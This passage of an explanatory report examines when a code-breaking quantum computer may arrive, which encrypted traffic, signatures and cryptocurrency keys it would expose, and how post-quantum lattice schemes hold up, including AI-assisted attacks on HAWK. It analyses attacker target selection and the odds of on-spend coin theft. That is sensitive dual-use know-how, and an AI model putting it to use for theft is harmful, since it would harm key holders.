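Government bodies have generally expected a longer wait. In June 2025 the US Government Accountability Office put a code-breaking machine 10 to 20 years away, according to *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report*, which disputes that estimate as far too late. A study commissioned by the German information-security agency BSI estimated that such machines would "with high probability" exist within 16 years. The study called this estimate conservative, and readers disagreed about what that meant. In the mailing-list thread *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, Bernstein (2025) points out a similar confusion over the Global Risk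 Institute's "optimistic" average, since an early machine would be good news for its builders but bad for security.

Others expect a longer wait. mdrquantum thinks a machine is unlikely before 2035 and that none of the designs published in early 2026 meaningfully changes the timeline. This seems too dismissive of designs that need a tenth as many qubits, though a machine with fewer qubits may be harder to build. Kalai, who bases his case on correlated noise, and the computer scientist Leonid Levin expect no such machine at all. Levin told Aaronson in April that none of the experimental progress of the past 25 years had changed his mind.

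These forecasts also concern different events. mdrquantum rejects the idea of a single "Q-Day" on which encryption fails everywhere. In its scenario, a laboratory first breaks one key, then learns to do so reliably, and perhaps five to ten machines follow, each recovering 50 to 100 keys a year. That rate fits RSA-2048 on a machine like Gidney's. A machine that broke an elliptic-curve key every twenty minutes could recover about 26,000 a year, so the period when only the most valuable targets are at risk might be short.

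Prediction markets add little so far. In January 2026, prices on the US market Kalshi implied a roughly 40% chance that a useful quantum computer would exist by 2030. But a machine can be useful for chemistry long before it can break an encryption key, so those prices are not an estimate of the threat to encryption. They also predate most of the year's results.

### Interests and track records

Many of the people who publish dates for such a machine have something to sell. In the survey reports, evolutionQ declares its commercial interest. Project Eleven, which sells post-quantum protection for digital assets, gives 2033 as its baseline date. Forrester, which published *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, advises companies on technology. Hardware companies need investors, and their plans are ambitious. QuEra, which builds neutral-atom machines, has promised thousands of logical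 qubits by 2028 or 2029, with only 20 physical qubits for each, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). If QuEra managed that with low enough error rates, it would have enough logical qubits to attack elliptic-curve cryptography.

Some people also have a financial interest in predicting late dates. Those who hold or trade cryptocurrency lose money if buyers start to fear that quantum computers will steal coins. An article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC calls a code-breaking machine in the 2020s extremely unlikely because public hardware is still far from the published requirements. That reasoning is sound, though limited, and many independent experts agree. A financial interest is a reason to check an argument rather than reject it, and it matters more when a forecaster gives a date without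 stating which machine, error rate or growth rate it assumes.

The results also depend heavily on who is asked. In the *Quantum Readiness Outlook*, a survey by DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, 85% of respondents expected someone to break current encryption within ten years, and about half expected it within five. Only three of the 32 quantum researchers in the 2024 Global Risk Institute survey put the five-year chance at about 50% or more. Researchers know the hardware far better, but they are not neutral either, because people who think quantum computers are impossible are unlikely to spend their careers building them.

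Few forecasts can be checked yet. In 2015 Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. No public machine has done so, but he gave that outcome a six-in-seven chance, so it is weak evidence about his judgement. Sevilla and Riedel report that 23% of the experts in the 2019 survey thought a machine likely or very likely by 2030, and half thought so for 2035. The 2030 estimate can be checked in four years.

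In the surveys, the regular respondents' estimates of how likely the machine is to exist by a given calendar year have stayed roughly level. Those estimates would have fallen if the expected date had kept receding, so the surveys don't fit well with the old joke that the machine, like fusion power, is always ten years away. Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns* repeats the joke but notes that the hardware now makes fewer errors.

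### Why a migration deadline is not a forecast

The White House has set a 2030 date for key establishment, and Google has called for finishing the migration by 2029. News reports often treat such deadlines as predictions of when the machine will arrive. APNIC, for instance, cites Google's date as a sign that the expected arrival has moved up from 2035.

A government sets a deadline based on how much risk it can accept, how long its data must stay secret and how quickly its agencies can replace their systems. An agency that saw only a 5% chance of a machine by 2030 could still choose that year, because being late would do far more harm than being early. It could also choose a later date than it considers safe if the work cannot go any faster. Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, likewise describes his job as assessing risk for his users, not predicting when the hardware will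 be ready.

Google's 2029 date reveals little about when anyone expects a machine, because people with different forecasts support it. Aaronson told Semafor that finishing by 2029 would be wise because a machine could plausibly exist by then. The security researcher Bruce Schneier does not expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near that year, but he supports the date because organisations benefit from being able to replace their cryptography quickly, whatever the reason for replacing it (Schneier, 2026). Google's choice may still be informative, since the company builds quantum computers and can see its results before publishing them. But the choice suggests only that Google cannot rule out a machine by around 2029, not that it expects one.

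## Which secrets and systems are exposed, and from when?

Encrypted traffic is exposed from the moment somebody records it, because a later quantum computer could decrypt the recording. Digital signatures are safe until such a computer exists, but after that an attacker could forge software updates, certificates and payments. Early quantum computers would break few keys, so their owners would choose the keys that give access to the most and leave most people's traffic unread. Exposure is easiest to measure for cryptocurrencies, because their ledgers show which public keys are visible and how much money each one controls.

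### Harvest now, decrypt later

Security agencies use the phrase "harvest now, decrypt later" for recording encrypted data today to read it once a CRQC exists. Recording needs no quantum computer. An attacker taps a cable, router or wireless link and copies the traffic. For a TLS connection, the copy has to include the opening messages, which contain the key shares, as well as the encrypted data. The attacker also needs some record of who was communicating to find the valuable conversations later.

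Once a capable quantum computer exists, the attacker needs it only to break one key share per connection, and an ordinary computer can do the rest. A recording is useless to the attacker if it starts halfway through the connection, or if the connection used post-quantum key establishment and that method remains unbroken. Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that Google Chrome and the network company Cloudflare already support post-quantum protection in some services, but it doesn't protect older recordings.

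Storage limits how much traffic anyone can harvest. A full 10-gigabit link carries 108 terabytes a day, or about 39 petabytes a year. At $20 per terabyte, the disks to store a year of that traffic would cost about $800,000. A state can afford that for a few chosen links, but a modern undersea cable carries thousands of times more. Storing only the messages of selected targets is much cheaper, since a million emails of 50 kilobytes each fit on a memory stick.

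Most recorded data also loses its value quickly, because card numbers expire and people change their passwords. But medical records, informants' names and weapons designs can stay sensitive for decades. If a secret sent in 2026 has to last 20 years, any quantum computer built before 2046 that can break its encryption threatens it. Michele Mosca's inequality, which planners use to decide when to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, starts from this reasoning.

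Some cryptocurrencies store encrypted data on a public ledger, so anyone with a copy of the ledger already has that data without intercepting anything. Zcash's ledger holds the encrypted details of private transactions, next to an elliptic-curve key that helped to create the encryption key. Babbush and colleagues explain that an attacker with a CRQC who knew the recipient's address could decrypt the amount and any attached message.

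### What is known about harvesting

Officials describe harvesting as a current danger. The G7's cybersecurity working group highlighted it in a September advisory (Woollacott, 2026, *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*). The White House and the NSA have given similar warnings, but no government has supported these warnings with a public example of an adversary's archive.

The best evidence concerns the agencies of the countries giving the warnings. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show that the British agency GCHQ tapped fibre-optic cables in bulk, keeping the content for about three days and the records of who contacted whom for about 30 days. NSA rules from 2009, also leaked by Snowden, allowed the agency to keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. An older precedent is the Venona project, in which American codebreakers worked until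 1980 on Soviet messages intercepted in the 1940s.

So at least one agency has had a policy of keeping encrypted messages it could not yet read. Other large intelligence services presumably do the same, some of them now with quantum computers in mind. How much they keep is unknown. GCHQ's three-day limit suggests that bulk interception is mainly for finding material worth keeping, and that no agency stores everything.

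### Forged signatures

A forger doesn't need recordings, because the public key that checks a signature is usually available to anyone. Babbush and colleagues list many systems that rely on elliptic-curve signatures, including firmware updates, electronic passports and administrators' logins to cloud servers.

A phone or industrial controller checks updates against a public key stored in the device. An attacker who computed the matching private key would still have to deliver the malicious update, for example by breaking into the update server or intercepting the connection. Some devices store the key in read-only memory, so equipment sold today with a 20-year life may still depend on that key when a quantum computer can break it.

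An attacker with a certificate authority's private key could issue a certificate for any website. Chrome and Safari also require signed receipts from at least two public certificate logs, so the attacker would have to either publish the false certificate there, where the site's owner might notice it, or break the logs' keys too. To impersonate a site, the attacker would also need to control the victim's connection.

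The chip in an electronic passport contains the holder's name and photograph, signed by the issuing state. A forger with the state's signing key could produce chip data for an invented person that passes the electronic check at a border, but would still need a convincing booklet.

Legal records are the main exception to the rule that quantum computers don't threaten signatures retroactively. A forger with a quantum computer in 2040 could sign a contract in someone else's name and date it 2020. People could also deny contracts they really signed by claiming they were forged. A court could still trust an old document if someone had deposited a copy, or its hash, with a reliable archive before such a computer existed.

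### Which keys are worth breaking

A machine built to the original Pinnacle design of Webster and colleagues would take a month to break one RSA-2048 key, so its owner could break 12 a year. Gidney and Ekerå's 20-million-qubit design would take eight hours per key, so it could break about 1,100 a year. Hundreds of millions of websites use encryption, so an attacker with either machine would have to choose targets carefully.

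Forward secrecy makes it much harder for an attacker with a quantum computer to read all the traffic they have recorded. Suppose an attacker has recorded a year of traffic to a mail server that handles 10,000 connections a day. In older versions of TLS, a client could encrypt the session's secret with the server's long-lived RSA key, and breaking that one key would open all 3.65 million recorded sessions. If every session used fresh key shares, as forward secrecy requires, the attacker would have to break each one separately. Even a machine that broke an elliptic-curve key every 20 minutes would need 139 years to open them all. This protection depends on servers creating fresh key shares for each session, and some reuse them for hours to save computing time.

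Links that carry a lot of traffic under one key are better targets. An encrypted tunnel between two offices might renew its keys every eight hours, or 1,095 key exchanges a year. The same machine could break all of them in 15 days and expose everything the offices sent each other that year.

An attacker with many targets may also need less computation per key. Babbush and colleagues describe an earlier design by Daniel Litinski that needs about 200 million Toffoli gates to break one elliptic-curve key, but only about 50 million per key when it shares work across several keys.

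An attacker who breaks one signing key can forge signatures that every device trusting that key will accept, until somebody notices and revokes the key. Attackers have a reason to use a broken key sparingly, because a manufacturer that found a malicious update with a valid signature would know something was wrong. Attackers can also steal keys by hacking or bribery, often more cheaply than by using a quantum computer. Quantum attacks would therefore be most useful against keys kept in hardware security modules, which are devices designed never to release them.

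| Target | Keys to break | What the attacker gains | Exposed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web session with fresh key shares | 1 per session | one conversation | the day of recording |
| Server that received session secrets under its RSA key | 1 | every recorded session under that key | the day of recording |
| Office tunnel, new keys every eight hours | 3 a day | all traffic between the offices | the day of recording |
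| Website's own signing key | 1 | impersonation until the certificate expires | the first machine |
| Manufacturer's update key | 1 | malicious updates for every device that trusts it | the first machine |

Website keys are becoming less attractive to an attacker with a slow quantum computer, because industry rules will limit web certificates to 47 days from March 2029. An attacker who needed a month to break a key would have about 17 days left to use it, unless the site kept the same key when it renewed the certificate.

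### Bitcoin's visible keys

A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but Bitcoin has no way to do so. Anyone who can sign with the right private key can spend the coins, and the ledger shows how much each key controls.

How easily an attacker can find the public key depends on the type of address. Babbush and colleagues report that a little over 1.7 million bitcoin, nearly 9% of the total, are in early "pay-to-public-key" outputs, which display the key. About a million of these are thought to belong to Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. Most later address types show only a hash of the key, which a quantum computer could not feasibly reverse, so the key stays hidden until the owner first spends from the address. Many owners, including large exchanges, keep using the same address after its key becomes visible. A 2021 upgrade called Taproot increased the exposure by putting a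 public key back on the ledger, and about a fifth of Bitcoin transactions used it in 2025. In all, about 6.9 million bitcoin, roughly a third of the total, have visible keys.

All of these coins are vulnerable to an "at-rest" attack, in which the attacker can take days or months to compute the private key. Many early outputs hold 50 bitcoin, the mining reward at the time, worth about $2.3 million at early December's price of $47,000 per coin. If Satoshi's million coins are all in such outputs, taking them would require breaking about 20,000 keys. A fast-clock machine that needed nine minutes per key could do this in 125 days. A slow-clock machine at 14 hours per key, the fastest rate Babbush and colleagues consider for one, would need 32 years.

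Coins whose public keys are hidden are vulnerable only while their owner is spending them. The payment reveals the public key and remains pending until a miner adds the payment to the ledger in a new block. In an "on-spend" attack, the thief computes the private key during that wait and broadcasts a rival payment with a higher fee. New Bitcoin blocks arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, so a thief who needs nine minutes to compute the key has a chance of e^(−9/10), or 41%, of finishing before the next block. Against Litecoin, a similar currency with blocks every two and a half minutes on average, the chance would be less than 3%. These figures assume that the victim's payment would enter the next block, and congestion would improve the thief's chances. Eleven machines working together could be 6.5 times faster, which would raise the chance against Bitcoin to about 87%.

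Owners could respond by raising their own fees. But the thief is bidding with the owner's coins and can offer nearly all of them, so miners might end up with most of the money. Sending the payment privately to a trusted miner would reduce the risk.

### Ethereum's accounts and contracts

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, adds a block every 12 seconds, which is too fast for early machines to carry out on-spend attacks. At-rest attacks are a bigger problem for Ethereum than for Bitcoin, because people keep the same account for years and the first payment from it permanently reveals its public key. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast-clock machine could break the keys of the 1,000 richest exposed accounts in less than nine days. Those accounts hold 20.5 million ether, worth about $30 billion in early December.

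Other keys control far more than the balance of their own account. Ethereum runs programs called smart contracts, which administrators can often change using their keys. About $200 billion in tokenised assets depends on such keys, including stablecoins, which are meant to track an ordinary currency. A thief with one of these keys could create unbacked tokens, although an issuer that noticed quickly could halt trading and would still have its reserves.

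A single quantum computation could enable repeated attacks that need only ordinary computers. Part of Ethereum lets participants check that data is available without downloading all of it. The security of this check depends on a secret number that the people who set it up were supposed to destroy. An attacker could use a quantum computer once to recover that number from public values, then use or sell it for repeated attacks.

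### What developers had decided by December 2026

The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the network's development, aims to make all three layers of the main network quantum-resistant by December 2029, according to its *EF Protocol* (2026). These layers run transactions, agree on new blocks and store data. The Foundation is planning for a code-breaking machine as early as 2030, an assumption it calls deliberately aggressive, and will review the date with outside experts in January 2027. The full upgrade requires a major release every 7.2 months on average. A reduced version, meant to keep the network running with weaker guarantees, could be ready by December 2029 with one release a year. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, hopes to finish a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake's Broader 2028 Hope* (2026).

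Bitcoin has no comparable organisation, and its developers have agreed on much less. CoinLab's *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures top priority* (2026) reports that nine of them, including Pieter Wuille, made these signatures their top priority on 3 December. They promised to draft, by the end of January 2027, a signature scheme, a way to use it in Bitcoin's scripting language and at least one new type of output. They cited the discoveries that the NSA had confirmed the day before, but wrote that they knew of no concrete attack. They signed as individuals, and any change would still need public review and adoption by users.

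*Bitcoin developers detail post-quantum upgrade as industry giants pledge support* (Shen, 2026) describes an early outline of the upgrade, centred on a signature scheme called SHRINCS. The outline also offers a larger elliptic curve, P-521, as an option to ease adoption, although Shor's algorithm would break that curve too.

### Coins that nobody moves

New signatures protect only the coins that owners move to new addresses. Babbush and colleagues count about 2.3 million bitcoin with visible public keys at addresses that have made no payment for at least five years. These coins were worth about $108 billion at early December's price. Many of the owners have probably died or lost their private keys.

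One option is to "burn" the coins by changing the rules so that nobody can spend them. Jameson Lopp, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a version of this in July 2025 that would eventually reject all old-style signatures. It is partly meant to make people upgrade, and Lopp (2025) warns holders in *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* that if they "fail to upgrade", they "will certainly lose access" to their funds. The first stage would stop payments to old addresses three years after new ones became available, according to CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin developers proposing quantum upgrade warn 25% of total BTC supply exposed*, and a later stage would freeze any coins still in the old addresses. Burning would keep the coins from thieves and prevent a flood of sales, but it would also confiscate the savings of anyone who was slow to upgrade and weaken Bitcoin's promise that nobody can take away a holder's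 coins.

Leaving the rules alone would formally keep that promise, but the coins would go to whoever first had a capable quantum computer. A compromise called Hourglass would limit how many old outputs people could spend, for example to one per block. That would barely slow a single fast-clock machine, which needs about nine minutes per key. At 50 bitcoin per block, 7,200 old coins a day could reach the market, 16 times as many as miners now create.

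Governments could instead legalise salvage, treating the coins like sunken treasure and licensing companies to recover them. Babbush and colleagues favour a legal framework for salvage, and also suggest that governments advise the Bitcoin community to burn the coins. They argue that a ban on taking the coins would leave them to criminals and hostile states. The argument is strong if the coins stay spendable, but most of its proponents work at Google, which is building quantum computers and could profit from licensed salvage. The law is also unsettled, because American rules on unclaimed property assume that a business holds the asset for its owner, and nobody holds dormant bitcoin that way.

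A salvager's signature would look the same as the owner's on the ledger. Some owners could still prove their claim with the list of words from which their wallet generated its keys, since a quantum computer cannot recover that list from the public key. Babbush and colleagues therefore propose sending recovered coins to a separate ledger where owners could present such proof. This would help few holders of the oldest coins, which predate those word lists.

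An informal poll at a 2025 conference on quantum computing and Bitcoin found roughly equal support for burning, Hourglass and doing nothing. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy is one of the largest holders of bitcoin, rejects a freeze, as Prior (2026) reports in *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*. Burning and Hourglass both need broad agreement to change Bitcoin's rules, so if the dispute continues, the coins will remain exposed to the first owner of a quantum computer capable of taking them.

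## Will the replacement cryptography hold?

Nobody has published an attack that comes close to breaking the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, at the sizes people use. But both rely on the same family of lattice problems. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of these problems far faster than cryptographers had expected. The algorithm is useless against real keys, though someone may improve it. Standards that rely on other mathematics exist, but they need larger keys or signatures.

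### Equations with small errors

Most lattice cryptography uses a problem called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is a pair of numbers, x = 4 and y = 7, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Then 2x + 3y is 12, 5x + y is 10 and 6x + 4y is 1. Anyone who sees two of these equations can find x and y with school algebra.

The owner of the secret therefore adds a small hidden error to each result, here +1, −1 and +1, and publishes

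2x + 3y ≈ 13
5x + y ≈ 9
6x + 4y ≈ 2

Solving the first two equations as if they were exact gives x = 5 and y = 1, which is wrong and misses the third result by 2, more than any of the errors. With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 289 pairs and find that only the true one comes within 1 of every result. With hundreds of unknowns, there are far too many combinations to try, and algebra fails because multiplying and adding equations makes the errors grow until they hide the answer.

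The published equations can serve as a public key. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them, say the first and third, which gives 8x + 7y ≈ 15. If the bit is 0, the sender transmits this sum unchanged. If it is 1, the sender first adds 8, about half of 17, which turns 15 into 6. The owner knows that 8x + 7y is exactly 13. If 15 arrives, it is off by only 2, so the bit is 0. If 6 arrives, it is off by 10, which is closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so the bit is 1.

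The exact results for all possible x and y, plus all points reached by adding multiples of 17 to their coordinates, form a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, here in three-dimensional space. The point (12, 10, 1) is on the grid, and the published point (13, 9, 2) is just off it. Finding the secret means finding the grid point nearest the published one, which is easy in three dimensions but seems to be extremely hard in several hundred.

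### How ML-KEM agrees on a key

ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, uses remainders after division by 3,329. Its smallest version, ML-KEM-512, has 512 unknowns, each between −3 and 3.

In a TLS connection, the browser generates a large table of random numbers A, a secret list s and a list of small errors e. It computes t = As + e and sends t to the server, along with a short seed that the server uses to regenerate A. The server picks a random 256-bit number m and a list of small numbers r. It sends back u = rA plus small errors, and v = rt plus small errors plus an encoding of m, in which each 1 in m adds about half of 3,329. The browser then computes v − us. The large term rAs cancels, leaving only the encoding of m and some small errors. The browser rounds the errors away to recover m, and both sides hash m to get their shared key.

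An attacker could send the browser malformed values of u and v and learn about s from how the browser responds. To prevent this, the browser repeats the server's encryption using the m it recovered. If the result differs from the u and v it received, the browser continues with an unrelated key, and the attacker learns nothing useful.

An eavesdropper sees only noisy equations, and the best practical attacks search for unusually short vectors in a lattice built from them. By a common rule of thumb, finding the shortest vector in b dimensions takes about 2^(0.292b) steps. Against ML-KEM-512, an attacker has to do this in about 400 dimensions, which takes roughly 2¹¹⁷ steps. Quantum search lowers the 0.292 in the exponent only to about 0.26.

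### What the structure saves and risks

The random table A in ML-KEM is not completely random. It consists of square blocks in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with the sign of the number that wraps around reversed. A block of four rows might be

(3, 1, 4, 2)
(−2, 3, 1, 4)
(−4, −2, 3, 1)
(−1, −4, −2, 3)

The first row of each block determines the rest. In ML-KEM each block has 256 rows, and this number is called the degree, n. The number of blocks along each side of the table is the rank, k, which is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level. Mathematicians call lattices of this kind module lattices, and the corresponding problem Module-LWE.

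This structure makes the arithmetic much faster and the keys much smaller. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses learning with errors without any such structure, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512. But an attacker may be able to exploit the structure. For example, shifting a short vector in a module lattice block by block gives another short vector, so anyone who finds one immediately has 256. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains, however, that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat these lattices as generic.

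### Signatures and alternatives to lattices

ML-DSA uses the same kind of lattice for signatures. The signer has a public key t = As + e, like the browser's. To sign a message, the signer picks a random list y, computes Ay, and hashes a rounded version of it together with the message to get a challenge c. The signature contains c and z = y + cs. The verifier computes Az − ct, which is close to Ay, and checks that it leads to the same challenge and that the numbers in z are small. Some values of z would leak information about s, so the signer discards those and tries again, usually a few times.

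SLH-DSA uses no lattices and relies only on hash functions, which quantum search barely weakens. In the simplest hash-based signature, the signer picks two secret numbers for each bit of the message and publishes their hashes. To sign, the signer reveals the first number if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Nobody can forge a signature without reversing a hash, but each key can safely sign only one message. SLH-DSA combines an enormous number of more compact limited-use keys into a tree, so that one short public key can be used to verify signatures made with any of them. Its signatures are large, and signing is slow.

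HQC, which NIST selected in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM, is based on error-correcting codes. Like ML-KEM, it hides a message behind noisy equations, but the numbers are bits and the noise is a limited number of flipped bits. The recipient's secret removes most of the noise, and a code corrects the rest. HQC also uses blocks of shifted rows to save space, so it still depends on structure even though its underlying problem is different.

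The table gives sizes in bytes for the smallest version of each scheme. FN-DSA is another lattice signature, and NIST has been preparing a standard for it.

| Scheme | Relies on | Public key | Reply or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key establishment** | | | |
| X25519 | elliptic curve | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-512 | structured lattice | 800 | 768 |
| HQC-1 | error-correcting code | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |
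| FrodoKEM-640 | unstructured lattice | 9,616 | about 9,700 |
| **Signatures** | | | |
| Ed25519 | elliptic curve | 32 | 64 |
| FN-DSA-512 | structured lattice | 897 | 666 |
| ML-DSA-44 | structured lattice | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | hash function | 32 | 7,856 |

Most internet connections can carry an extra kilobyte or two without trouble. Signatures are harder to accommodate because a single web connection includes several.

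### Candidates that failed

As with factoring, the evidence that these problems are hard consists mostly of failed attempts to solve them. Cryptographers have relied on such evidence before and been wrong. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a key in a weekend for Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition. Rainbow relied on systems of quadratic equations, arranged in layers for efficiency, and the attack exploited the layers.

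Later that year, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate in the competition's fourth round that used maps between elliptic curves. Anthropic cites the result as a complete break that took an hour on a laptop. To agree on a key, SIKE's users had to publish the images of certain points on their curves, and Castryck and Decru used these to reconstruct the secret. The more general problem of finding a map between two such curves remains unsolved. Both attacks ran on classical computers and used something that the designers had added to a harder general problem.

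Lattice schemes have held up better over a longer period, but one claimed attack targeted the general problem they rely on. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) described a quantum algorithm that would have solved learning with errors in polynomial time when the errors were small enough relative to the modulus. ML-KEM's errors are larger relative to its modulus, so the algorithm would not have broken it directly. Other researchers found a mistake within days, and Chen withdrew the claim.

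### HAWK and AI-assisted attacks

In July 2026 HAWK, a scheme with short signatures, was the only lattice-based candidate left in NIST's competition for additional signature schemes. Its security relies on the difficulty of recognising that two differently described lattices are the same. In 2025 researchers had proved that HAWK would be much easier to attack if its lattice had an unusual symmetry, but nobody knew of such a symmetry. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found one in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

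HAWK's lattice comes from polynomials in a variable x. Replacing x with −x leaves the rules of their arithmetic unchanged, and the attack uses this symmetry to halve the dimension of the hardest step. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), from the consultancy blog PostQuantum, puts key recovery for HAWK-512 at no more than 2¹⁰⁸ operations, compared with the designers' estimate of 2¹⁵⁰. Under less cautious assumptions it may take about 2⁸¹. Nobody can carry out the attack on HAWK-512 today, but the researchers recovered working keys for a smaller test version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on one server.

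HAWK's designers helped verify the attack. They could restore the intended security by changing the polynomials or by roughly doubling the key size, though larger keys would remove much of the scheme's appeal. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack by a different method. Neither attack applies to ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA. The same Anthropic project also produced the attack on reduced-round AES, which covers 7 of the 10 rounds in AES-128 and needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

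HAWK had survived two years of expert review before an AI model found the symmetry in less than three days. Years without a successful attack are weaker evidence of security than they used to seem, especially for schemes that few people have examined. In other tests, an AI model found an error in the security proof of KINDI, an abandoned lattice scheme for key establishment, and turned it into a working attack. ML-KEM's survival is stronger evidence because people, and now AI models, have studied it far more than either of those schemes.

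### Simon's draft

In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose 1994 quantum algorithm helped inspire Shor's, posted a draft that seemed to threaten every kind of lattice-based cryptography. It concerned the dihedral coset problem, in which the solver must find a number s from many quantum states. Each state is an equal superposition of (0, z) and (1, z + s), where z is random and different each time, s is always the same, and the second number wraps around at some large N. Measuring a state gives only one of the two pairs, which alone reveals nothing about s.

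Oded Regev showed in the early 2000s that a fast solution to the dihedral coset problem would also solve important lattice problems. The best known quantum method, due to Greg Kuperberg, takes about 2^√(log N) steps, which is much better than trying every possible value of the secret s. But *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) explains that Regev's translation turns a lattice problem in n dimensions into one where N is about 2^(n²). Kuperberg's method then takes about 2^n steps, so the quantum advantage disappears.

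Daniel Simon claimed to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If he had been right, the most direct consequences would have been for plain learning with errors, and therefore for FrodoKEM, which cautious agencies recommend because it has no structure. As *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts, reviewers quickly found gaps in the proof, and on 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed that no better proof could rescue the algorithm.

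Each state comes with a classical label that the solver needs to interpret it. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry observed that Simon's algorithm uses little more than the top third of each label. They proved that any algorithm of this type that keeps so little can guess the last bit of s barely better than a coin toss, with an advantage that shrinks roughly as 2^(−n/3). Simon's algorithm is therefore either wrong or takes at least about 2^(n/9) steps. They also published code for checking the argument by computer. Simon revised the draft in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

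Their theorem rules out one approach but does not show that the problem is hard. Bai and colleagues have solved a variant of the problem for moduli that are powers of two, in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) treats another variant, with moduli that have only small prime factors. ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, is itself a prime. Bai and colleagues' method also needs many more states than the translation from learning with errors provides.

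### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. The most important describes a quantum algorithm for the type of module lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that independent cryptographers and the US government had received drafts two weeks earlier. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts from universities and industry, which also published an assessment on 30 November.

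CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the degree, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If the rank stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in n. To see how slowly such a cost grows, ignore poly(k) and take the logarithm to base 2. At n = 256 the formula gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. At n = 512 it gives 512⁹, or 2⁸¹. Doubling the degree therefore makes the attack about 130,000 times more expensive. If the cost were 2ⁿ instead, the same change would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶. Cryptographers had expected growth of the second kind, even against quantum computers.

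The standards do not increase n, however. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep it at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank, which is in the exponent. If poly(k) were k², for example, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would quadruple the exponent. The hidden constants are also enormous. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it needs. Against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the estimate was far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That is 256 raised to a power above 125, whereas the power in the simplified formula is 8. The older attacks need roughly 2¹¹⁷ steps against the same keys, so they remain far better for an attacker than the new algorithm.

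FN-DSA differs slightly in that it has a low, fixed rank and gains security by increasing its degree, from 512 to 1,024, which is the parameter the new attack handles well. Ryan lists it with ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the schemes whose strength researchers should reassess, though its degrees are still far smaller than the attack requires.

Opinions differed more about the theory than about the practical danger. Before the paper was public, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems could "no longer be considered quantumly hard". After reading it, he added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the required computation grows with rank (update quoted in Tsai, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, 2026). CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation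 needed to break the standards. A practical attack would have to remove most of the exponent, so a moderate improvement would change nothing for users. However, cryptographers can no longer assume that quantum algorithms are unable to exploit this structure at all.

The other three papers support unstructured lattices. CIRG says they strengthen the theoretical foundations of cryptography based on such lattices. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on these systems, which CIRG treats as meaningful evidence for their security. Aaronson says he asked in 2022 why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and never got a fully convincing answer. The failures of Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK also support the case for less structure, because they resulted from added structure or information. But Chen's and Simon's algorithms would have applied to unstructured lattices too if they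 had worked, so larger keys would protect against only some of the possible advances.

Anthropic also reported no improvement in classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems. But CIRG mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that follow from OpenAI's separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles with n variables must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. The new lattice attacks are "slightly subexponential", meaning the exponent in their running time grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem. Such a result can be important in theory without making any key of a realistic size easier to break, but it deserves attention because a practical version would need no quantum computer.

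### What the reviewers advise

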